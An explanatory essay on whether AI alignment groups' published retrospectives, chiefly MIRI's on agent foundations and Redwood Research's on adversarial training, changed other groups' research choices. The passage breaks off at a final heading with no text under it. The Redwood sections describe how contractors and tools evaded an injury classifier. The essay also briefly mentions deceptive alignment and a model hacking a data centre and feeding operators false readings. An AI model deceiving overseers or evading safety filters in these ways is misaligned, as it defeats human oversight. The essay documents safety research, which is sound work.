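# Whether published retrospectives changed other AI alignment groups' research choices

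## What a retrospective is and what would count as influence

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence follow human intentions, avoid causing harm in the process and stay under human control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes the subject in roughly these terms when announcing its grants. Researchers have not yet settled on a method. Groups work for years on different approaches, some of which fail, and occasionally a group publishes an account of what went wrong.

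People in the field call such a write-up a retrospective or a postmortem. The usual argument for publishing one is that other groups can learn from it and avoid the same mistake. It has influenced others if anyone changed what they studied, whom they hired or what they funded because of it. This is hard to establish, partly because so many different organizations help decide what alignment researchers work on.

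### Who chooses the research

Some of these bodies are nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The companies that build the most capable models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also run alignment teams. Universities host groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and governments have set up institutes like UK AISI. Training programmes matter too, since newcomers tend to start on whatever their mentors study. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, points beginners to two such programmes, MATS and SPAR, which match people with a mentor for a first project.

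Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 giving for twelve other funders. Their figures add up to about $850 million, but this counts some money twice because funders give through one another.

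Funders suggest research topics as well as accepting or rejecting researchers' proposals. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed research areas, drawn up with technical advisers, and set out about $40 million to spend on them over five months. A retrospective might lead a funder to leave a topic off such a list, and it might need to persuade very few people. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, relied on twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, by Manifund's count.

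The categories overlap, because a company can influence outside research by funding it and a nonprofit can both receive and make grants. UK AISI does research and also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme that made 60 awards in its first round. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which announced a $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Resolution, a new nonprofit currently funded entirely by a Coefficient grant of up to $160 million, plans to pass a small part of it on to researchers elsewhere.

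### What makes a document a retrospective

*Postmortems and Retrospectives*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment writing appears, defines a retrospective as a reflection on past actions that looks at what went well, what didn't and what caused the failures. A retrospective has to describe actions and outcomes and judge the choices behind them, which distinguishes it from a post that only reports a change of belief about the world. *Postmortems and retrospectives* on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, adds that the author may discuss whether and how anyone should run a similar project in future.

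A slightly narrower definition works better for tracing influence between research groups. A retrospective is a group's own published account of what a research effort tried, what failed and what the group will do next. The words "own" and "next" distinguish retrospectives from two similar kinds of writing.

An ordinary paper with a negative result resembles a retrospective, but it reports a finding and leaves readers to decide what to do with it. One example concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites a neural network's internal activity as a small number of active features that people then try to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs on a range of tasks. They allowed that SAEs might still help elsewhere, and urged researchers to test such tools against strong baselines. Their companion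 post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes their goal as providing "a single rigorous data point".

Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work inside. In the post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave results that they "didn’t consider a good fit for turning into a paper" and announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. The experiments resemble the paper's, but the announcement makes the post a retrospective because other groups can copy or reject the team's decision as well as cite its results.

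A retrospective need not contain a negative result in the scientific sense. In 2022, Redwood Research looked back on a project that had missed its goal and did not think it had demonstrated a negative result. A project can fail because the idea was bad or because the team carried it out badly, and an honest account may leave open which was the case. This makes it harder for other groups to decide whether the failure is relevant to their own plans.

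The other kind of writing close to a retrospective is the critique, which mainly judges other people's work. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) has "A Postmortem" in its subtitle, but it is a critique of the whole field, which Wentworth compares to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth is an alignment researcher, but he is an outsider to most of the projects he criticises. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment researchers came to speed up AI development, is closer to a retrospective, because Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and regrets some of his own conduct. But most of it judges other people's decisions, so it also counts as a critique. The distinction matters because a group that reports its own failure is usually acting against its interest, which makes the report more believable, while a critic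 may have wanted the project to fail all along.

### Three grades of evidence

In an invented example, a lab called Northgate spends two years training models to explain their own answers, discovers that the explanations are often false, and publishes a retrospective saying it will stop. A second lab, Harbour, has been planning something similar.

Harbour's next paper cites the Northgate report in its survey of earlier work. This is a mention, the weakest grade of evidence for influence. It shows that someone at Harbour knew about the report and thought it worth citing, but they may have cited it only to explain why they expected their own version to go better.

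Now suppose Harbour's director writes in the lab's annual plan that it has shelved the project because of what Northgate found. This stated reason is much stronger evidence of influence, but it isn't proof, because people often don't know why they made a decision and find a respectable explanation afterwards. For example, Harbour's only engineer for the project might have just resigned, and the director might have cited Northgate's report because it sounded better.

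The strongest grade is a changed decision, which requires evidence that Harbour would have acted differently without the report. Suppose Harbour had already secured the money and advertised two jobs, but withdrew both adverts a week after the report came out, and the minutes of the meeting in between show no other new information. Suppose also that a third lab with much the same plan, whose staff had not read the report, went ahead. A changed decision is always an inference, because nobody can observe what Harbour would have done if Northgate had not published, but here the evidence would support it well.

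Harbour could also have changed its plans without mentioning Northgate in public, so a missing mention does not rule out the strongest grade. Starting a project can count as influence as well as stopping one. Harbour might, for instance, read the report, conclude that Northgate's models were too small and start a project it would otherwise have skipped.

### Rival explanations

Research groups rarely leave a record of how they made a decision. Usually the evidence is just that one group published a retrospective and, some months later, another group did something consistent with it. The retrospective could have influenced that choice, but there are several other possible explanations.

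When one group changes direction after another publishes a retrospective, both may have been reacting to a common cause. Alignment researchers watch the same models improve and read the same papers, so they often change direction at about the same time without persuading one another. For example, there are two explanations for the decline of agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of agents, goals and reasoning that MIRI pioneered. A reader commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment* blamed MIRI's own reports, saying that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field since 2005, instead says that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once it became clear that powerful AI would come from large neural networks. Both explanations could be true,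 and the order of events cannot show how much each contributed. Some retrospectives acknowledge this problem. Smith and colleagues, for instance, credited their change of priorities to their own results "and parallel work".

A funder may also have made its decision before the retrospective came out. Announcements can trail decisions by weeks or months, and public records trail further. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts six weeks between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The announcement followed in July 2026, and by 1 November the grant had still not reached Coefficient's public database, according to Manifund. Anyone who dated the decision from the database would place it months late, and might credit it to a retrospective published after the money was promised. Long commitments, on the other hand, may leave a funder with no decision for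 a new retrospective to change. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI for three years. The Alignment Project may have no such decision left either, since applications have closed and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

Findings also travel privately. Only hundreds of people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and many of them talk to each other. Ngo recalls that around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, wrote a long document arguing that sheer computing power would drive AI progress, and never released it. Ngo also admits that many people shaped events "in less legible ways" than those who published. Funders routinely rely on such channels. According to the MATS page on *Coefficient Giving*, drafting part of a call for proposals involves literature reviews and collecting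 opinions from many outsiders. A programme officer could easily hear that a project is failing a year before the retrospective appears. The failure would then have changed the decision without the publication adding anything, so the answer to the question would be neither yes nor no.

Lessons also spread when people change jobs, which is the easiest channel to overlook. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, a way to supervise AI in which two systems argue and a weaker judge decides, and worked on it at OpenAI. By the time the UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025, he was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and he now leads Resolution. Those organisations hardly needed to read about debate to learn of it. Jake Mendel went from research at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, to making technical safety grants at Coefficient, where he lists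 interpretability among his interests. When someone like Mendel or Irving acts on a lesson from an old job, a retrospective that records the lesson may look like the cause even though it had little influence.

### Why silence proves little

The absence of any stated reason is weak evidence at best that a retrospective had no effect. Groups explain what they are doing, but they seldom publish a list of the projects they considered and dropped. If a retrospective stops another lab from wasting two years on a project, there is no paper or job advert to show it.

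Funders' records are incomplete in the same way. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and lists of grants do not include refusals. The public record of grants that funders do make is also incomplete. Manifund found that the OpenAI Foundation had yet to publish the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. It also found that the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a regular backer of small alignment projects, had issued no narrative report on its grants since the one covering the period to March 2024.

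Research directions also rarely end with an announcement. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records just 14 closures or changes of focus by organisations across the whole period it covers, and observes that directions mostly get absorbed into something else or slip into the background. The count is surely too low, because the dataset contains only what one person managed to collect. Reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of, has no recorded event after 2017, but the number of papers on it kept growing under another name. The absence of an announcement therefore does not show that a retrospective was ignored, but a claim that it had influence still needs recorded evidence.

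### The six cases

Six cases have left enough of a record to examine. MIRI reported on its agent foundations research over several years. Redwood Research wrote about trying to make a language model reliably avoid describing injuries through adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make the model fail. Ought, a nonprofit, described its experiments on factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small parts that people or models can answer separately. OpenAI described an obstacle its debate project had run into. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind researchers later called for "pragmatic interpretability", which the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of completely reverse-engineering the network. Anthropic's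 interpretability team afterwards changed its priorities.

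## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reports on its research

MIRI has publicly changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main research programme in 2013. MIRI has since reported on more than one project, and it kept private the details of the one it called a failure. This differs from a common account, in which MIRI tried agent foundations for some years, failed and said so.

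### An agent inside its own world

Agent foundations starts from a gap in the standard theory of rational choice, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* using two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game on a screen, acts on it through a controller and can hold every possible version of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, and she also has to reason about her own decisions. The standard theory describes Alexei, but an AI system acting in the real world would be in Emmy's position, and nobody has an equally good theory for her.

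The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent's reasoning can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world is a second program, which pays the agent whatever bill it takes, and the agent can reason about the source code of both programs. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof that favours the five and takes it, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

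To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 beats 0 and take the five. The first half of S is then true, because the agent did get $5. The second half is true as well, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can work this out from its own source code. This is where a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 comes in. With □P standing for "P is provable", it reads:

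$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. Substituting S for P shows that S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. It turns down the ten because it has proved that the ten is worth nothing, but the proof is valid only because the agent turns down the ten. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof contains no logical error. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

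Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. The usual way to predict an action's outcome is to take the probability that the action and the outcome both happen and divide it by the probability of the action. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten divides zero by zero.

The dollar bills illustrate a more general question about what it means for something that is part of the world to consider doing otherwise. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director at the time, wrote in *2018 Update* that the aim was "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without "accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not expect answers to such questions to be instructions for building safe AI. One of Soares's examples was logical induction, a MIRI result on how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He pointed out that machine learning researchers weren't using it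 and weren't supposed to. He was excited because nobody could write down any such theory a few years earlier. Progress of this kind is hard to judge from outside even when all the work is public.

### From the 2017 push to the end of the team

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of work. It told donors in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it was exploring new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations.

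Soares's post of November 2018 gave the first long public account of these directions. It was more an announcement and a job advert than a retrospective, because nothing had failed yet. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. The alternative was meant to be transparent and easier to align from the start, though Soares warned that it would not soon handle tasks such as classifying pictures of cats. The team also wanted to build pieces of reasoning that people could inspect, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet studied on a computer. This work needed software engineers as well as mathematicians, and much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

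Soares also announced that MIRI would now keep most of its results internal unless staff decided to release them. One reason was that an insight into aligning powerful systems might also help someone build them. Another was that researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and reported thinking more freely in private. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would get harder, outside scientists would give less feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support.

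In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published a full retrospective. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This was partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He did not know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI did not yet have a new plan, but it listed some forms that one might take.

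MIRI spent the next two years looking for ideas, giving smaller-scale support to its existing programmes and debating other researchers, but no such plan emerged. In 2023 it began moving towards public communication and policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described these as the new top priority, alongside continued support for various technical programmes.

This support lasted only a few more months for agent foundations. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI progressed they had grown steadily more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's work, but had decided against giving it a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella. In a LessWrong comment on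 *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), an employee explained that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that he still thought it good that the field existed. By December MIRI's pessimism extended beyond agent foundations, and *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) said that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

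MIRI cited slow progress as a central reason for changing its research plans in 2020 and as the main reason in 2024. This gave other groups limited reason to change their own plans, because MIRI had not shown that the problems were unimportant or that nobody could solve them. A group that expected to have more time, or to work faster, could agree with everything in the reports and keep working on the same problems.

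### A misreading of the 2020 report

Some readers took the 2020 report to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. One of them asked LessWrong for other ideas in *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, because MIRI had apparently abandoned its main approach. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the institute was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017 but was still pursuing its older work on agent foundations and embedded agency.

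The 2020 report supports his claim. The public work that MIRI considered its most interesting that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of distinguishing an agent from its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which models a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Both are attempts to solve Emmy's problems. The person who had asked the question amended it and explained that by "agent foundations" they had meant any attempt at a basic understanding of agency, including the 2017 directions.

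The mistake was easy to make because in 2018 Soares had presented the new directions as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles, and told readers who weren't excited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't like the new work either. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 also doesn't separate the two lines of work. It dates the scaling back of "our alignment research program" to late 2020 and 2021, so anyone who starts from that summary could easily place the end of agent foundations at MIRI three and a half years too early.

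A student who dropped agent foundations in 2021 because of the report would have been reacting to something MIRI had not reported, but the report would still have changed the student's decision.

### Learning from research that nobody outside could read

A programmer with an idea in 2021 for a transparent alternative to gradient descent could learn from the 2020 report that capable people had spent over three years on something similar and lost hope. She could not learn whether they had tried her idea, or whether the theory was at fault or only MIRI's execution of it. By contrast, anyone can follow the proof in the five-and-ten problem and check whether a proposed fix avoids it.

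The report was decent evidence of how confident MIRI was, but readers could not tell from it what the mistake had been, so it was a poor guide to what to avoid.

MIRI had an argument for withholding the details. Soares compared two kinds of mathematical advance. Interval arithmetic puts guaranteed bounds on a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make the computer more powerful. Probability theory looked just as harmless, yet researchers relied on it heavily in discovering modern machine learning. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a new insight about alignment would be. Someone who takes this seriously may reasonably prefer an uninformative retrospective to one that risks revealing an insight that makes AI more powerful.

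Some people who worked under the policy came to doubt it. Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that his impression was that this slows it down significantly. He also wrote that there had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the staff came up with something good enough, but that it was unclear to him what. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes an even tighter arrangement. Kwa joined a small team under Soares's mentorship in 2022, and Soares would not tell the team most of his own detailed ideas because they were too close to insights that could speed up AI. Kwa came to think that the team had been too cautious.

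He added that after a year without impressive results he worried less about sharing what they had done. By that logic, MIRI might have shared its 2017 work once it had failed. But in 2020 Soares still had some hope for the theory behind that work, so his original reason for secrecy would still have applied. Years later, a reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for a list of recent outputs with their costs, and for projects too dangerous to describe, at least the hours spent and the general type. Soares had predicted this difficulty with donors when he announced the secrecy policy.

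### Who changed course afterwards

The LessWrong question is the clearest public response to the 2020 report. The person who asked it gave the report, or a misreading of it, as the reason for collecting alternatives. That counts in a small way as a stated reason, but the decision was only to start a discussion. In the answers, one person proposed studying ideas that spread from mind to mind and treating agents as their vehicles. Another would have started with simple things that visibly optimise, such as viruses and cells, and worked upwards. Someone else preferred a theory of how neural networks function, since these already work.

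Only one contributor to the thread argued from past difficulty, reasoning that the trouble agent foundations had run into suggested going back to check its underlying philosophy. Another admitted to recommending "what I've been working on". No group is known to have started a project because of the thread.

Kwa is the best-documented case of someone who left the subject. His team worked on idealised forms of goal-directed reasoning. By his account, they spent most of the year examining problems and dropping each one after a few days or months because it seemed intractable or irrelevant. They had too few concrete problems and hardly any feedback, and he went part-time in March 2023. He then wanted to work on interpretability and on control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). He said he wanted better feedback and that both fields had recently produced a lot of very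 good work.

No retrospective appears among these reasons. Kwa had joined MIRI almost two years after the 2020 report, hoping for an unlikely but very large success, so the report evidently hadn't put him off. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them sooner. MIRI also often advised researchers and engineers who didn't fit its own unusual openings to apply to Redwood. A count of moves from theory to experimental work in these years would therefore include people who moved because of a conversation or a referral.

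Others continued their research after the team closed in 2024. Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski that he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He returned to what he calls the Tiling Agents programme, which studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. He and his colleagues needed new funding, and a new organisation called AFFINE applied on behalf of several of them but received only a little. People discussing the closure on LessWrong regretted that the work had no institution to host it. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to its members concluded that the team would be better off outside an organisation that had no hope in its work.

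Former MIRI staff have kept producing results. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists recent papers by Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, alongside those of John Wentworth. Three small groups, Orthogonal, Dovetail and CORAL, took up similar research after 2020. People's reasons for entering the field may have little to do with MIRI's fortunes. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one researcher cited a comparative advantage in theory as a reason for choosing the field, despite believing that one more person would do more good by slowing AI down. That belief is close to MIRI's own later view of priorities.

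Wentworth is the most useful case because he publicly explained why MIRI's record didn't stop him. He had already spent a couple of years studying abstraction, the way a few summary facts can capture what matters about a complicated system. In late 2021 he published a plan for solving alignment that began with sorting out basic confusions about agency, and he gave it a better than even chance of working in time. MIRI had tried to sort these out for years without success, but Wentworth thought it hadn't been asking quite the right questions. It had mostly studied idealised AI designs that prove theorems about themselves, whereas he wanted a theory that would also cover bacteria, markets and trained neural networks.

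Garrabrant disagreed in part. He argued that MIRI's target had been close enough to Wentworth's that Wentworth should count MIRI's lack of progress at least as heavily as if it had pursued exactly his goal for half as long. But he added that this was not much evidence, since on average only about four people at MIRI had visibly worked on agent foundations over the previous decade. Wentworth agreed. Four people working for ten years, discounted by half, is about twenty years of one person's work, which is little for a problem that both men considered fundamental. This is a good reason not to read much into MIRI's difficulties, and it would apply to many other retrospectives in a field this small.

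MIRI's leaders and Wentworth also disagreed about time. MIRI's leaders stopped because they thought the work was too slow. Wentworth thought in 2021 that he should change strategy only if powerful AI was just 18 to 24 months away. His plan has changed little since. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) starts from the same confusions about agency and abstraction. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), written after MIRI had closed its team, he expects to stay with foundational questions until very late, even if time turns out to be short. Wentworth mentions MIRI's record carefully, but it does not appear to have changed anything he did.

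### The pessimistic essays

Other writings from MIRI may have had more effect than the reports. They were far more dramatic than the few paragraphs MIRI published about an unnamed project written in Haskell. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022 he published "Death with Dignity", which many readers took as an admission of defeat, and "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe that MIRI still recommends to newcomers. These essays are mostly forecasts and critiques of the whole field rather than retrospectives.

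If someone abandoned agent foundations in 2022 because MIRI seemed to have lost hope, the essays are a likelier cause than the 2020 report. The reader who blamed MIRI for the subject's decline, in a comment on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, recalled the institute more or less declaring defeat, which fits the essays better. In the 2020 report, Soares gave up on one project and promised to look for another. When MIRI announced its turn to policy in 2024, one commenter predicted that it would achieve little in politics and would mainly put people off technical research. That was a guess, but it shows that people in the field thought MIRI's pessimism could spread.

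Yet the essays don't explain well what people did instead. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that most other alignment research avoided the hard part of the problem, and they were at least as gloomy about it as about their own. A reader whom they fully convinced would have gone into policy or given up. Many researchers went into experiments on large neural networks, and the networks themselves are a better explanation for that. The models were suddenly impressive and available to study, and their progress also helped persuade MIRI's leaders that theory would arrive too late. These changes would have drawn people away from agent foundations even if MIRI had published nothing.

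MIRI's reports therefore clearly meet the standard for a mention. The forum question counts as a stated reason, though only for opening a discussion. There is no public evidence that the reports changed another group's decision. The closest is the comment about MIRI declaring defeat, which describes what other, unnamed people had concluded.

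## Redwood Research's report on adversarial training

Other groups had much more information for assessing Redwood Research's September 2022 retrospective than they had for MIRI's 2020 report, because Redwood had already published a paper on the project with its methods, error rates and samples of the text that fooled its system. They could check the conclusions and see what they would have done differently.

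### A filter for violent stories

In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs on which a model fails, add them to the training data with the right answers, retrain the model and repeat the process. Redwood, which began work in 2021, wanted to use this method against failures so serious that even one would be too many, such as an AI system disabling its supervisors. Average performance is a poor measure of this risk, because a system that behaved well a million times before failing this way would still have an excellent average.

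Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, proposed the project. It used stories in which somebody gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. People can usually recognise an injury in a story, but nobody can write a formula for one, and Redwood expected real catastrophes to be similarly hard to define.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two parts. A generator read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier, itself a small language model, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made one worse. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. It rejected more than half of the proposals, but contractors who compared the results found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered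 ones.

Redwood attacked the classifier in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, contractors rewrote violent passages using software that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The contractors had to get the score below 5% while keeping the injury in the story.

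Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury. Filtering with the baseline classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples, cut the rate to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. This improvement came from filtering very strictly. After adversarial training, the estimated rate was 0.002%. Each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set.

Estimating such low rates took some care. When a scene is violent, the classifier rejects most proposals, so the generator keeps trying and gets more chances to slip an injury through. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the share p(x) of sentences that the classifier would accept after each prompt x, and gave more weight to prompts where this share was small:

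$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} c(x,y)/p(x)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} 1/p(x)}$$

A is the set of test examples that the classifier accepted, and c(x,y) is 1 if people judged that someone is injured in sentence y and 0 if not. A prompt after which the classifier accepts one sentence in ten counts ten times as much as a prompt after which it accepts everything. Each classifier made only two errors, and the plausible range for both error rates ran from zero to more than 0.005%, so Redwood could not tell whether adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer.

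Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. Contractors using the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. The final classifier also caught most of the examples designed to fool earlier classifiers, which missed most of the examples designed to fool the final one. This suggests that training fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. However, both results concern the kind of attack Redwood had trained against.

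### The correction

In its first announcement, Redwood optimistically presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while waiting for a chance to behave differently.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked in a comment whether the adversarial training had worked. He had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, but this one had doubled the effort needed to find them. One of the researchers replied that they had also hoped for more, but thought the classifier was quite robust compared with normal machine learning models. In August, Daniel Ziegler, the team's leader, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

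The retrospective followed in September. Redwood Research wrote that it had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. It also added a note to the announcement admitting its tone had been too positive. BlueDot Impact's recording of the announcement for students on an AI safety course, *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, begins with this note.

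The correction rested partly on new experiments. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. Redwood also found that its classifier had barely learned from the software-assisted examples. Even with the cut-off at 50%, it passed more than 99% of held-out examples of this kind as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious.

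The attack software also helped less than it had first seemed to. In their paper, Ziegler and colleagues had reported a tenfold speed-up, based on an informal test in which one contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the word-replacement tool and only one in three and a half hours without it. A later comparison put the speed-up at about twofold, though Redwood guessed that it would be much larger for blatant failures like the exploding eyes.

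### Why it was not a negative result

Redwood did not think it had "successfully demonstrated a negative result", because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. For example, the classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Redwood doubted that a model of that size could learn much from so few adversarial examples. The team had also updated it only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. Ziegler told Filan that early in the project, someone had sorted the stories alphabetically before taking the first batch, so the generator learned mostly from fan fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider. By the time the team noticed, correcting this would have meant redoing a lot of work.

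Redwood concluded that a team that makes many mistakes shouldn't expect to make a system robust in a difficult setting. It thought the project gave little evidence about what a better-run attempt at an easier task would achieve, and it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures.

A lab that gave up adversarial training because of this report would therefore have drawn a conclusion that Redwood itself rejected. The lab might still have been right, because Redwood chose an artificially simple task, spent months on it and still failed, which is at least some evidence that the method is hard to use well. But the report could just as easily encourage a lab that thought it could avoid Redwood's mistakes.

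### Advice for the next attempt

Redwood had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character remarks that something had looked easy yesterday, which indirectly implies that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Training on such cases gives a classifier little exposure to blatant injuries, such as exploding eyes. In its report, Redwood recommended paying for the most blatant failures instead, and building better tools for finding them.

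It also recommended retraining much more often, in small batches. The contractors had found a few tricks that worked and used them repeatedly. Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to flag anything resembling these examples, without getting better at spotting injuries in other text. Frequent retraining would have made the old tricks useless and forced the contractors to look for new ones.

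Redwood's most widely used advice was that future projects should choose catastrophes that a model can cause only if it is competent. Its own classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence. A commenter later gave the example of "his mitochondria were liberated", which is horrible only to a reader who knows some biology. A bigger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little about alignment from the improvement. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers, such as a model hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require skill. A model capable of that should also be capable of refraining, so training it to refrain might be easier.

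Redwood suggested two changes that would have brought the injury task closer to this. It could have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator to avoid writing them, instead of training a classifier to catch them. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it couldn't describe an injury vividly. In his conversation with Filan, Ziegler made a related suggestion to define the catastrophe narrowly for testing but train the model to avoid a wider set of cases, leaving a margin for error.

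### The first readers

The replies to the retrospective were friendly and mostly technical. Quintin Pope showed that GPT-3 could recognise the injury in Thomas's example if asked to go through the text step by step. Thomas answered that this was unsurprising, since he had built the example to fool a different model, and that it mattered more how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself. Pope replied that GPT-3 got the example wrong when asked directly, so the step-by-step reasoning had helped.

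None of the commenters said they would start, stop or change a project of their own. Rubi Hudson asked why Redwood was stopping if it had so many ideas about what to fix. Ziegler said that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks that a computer could check. Someone else asked whether Redwood would repeat the work on larger models. Daniel Dewey called the idea of competent catastrophes particularly interesting.

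When Habryka returned to the post for LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2022, he praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results, and thought that it had not made a similar error since. His praise might encourage other groups to publish retrospectives, but it is little evidence of whether anyone used the contents of this one. LessWrong lists eleven other posts that link to the retrospective, including Redwood's own announcement and a table of votes from the review.

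### The critique of March 2023

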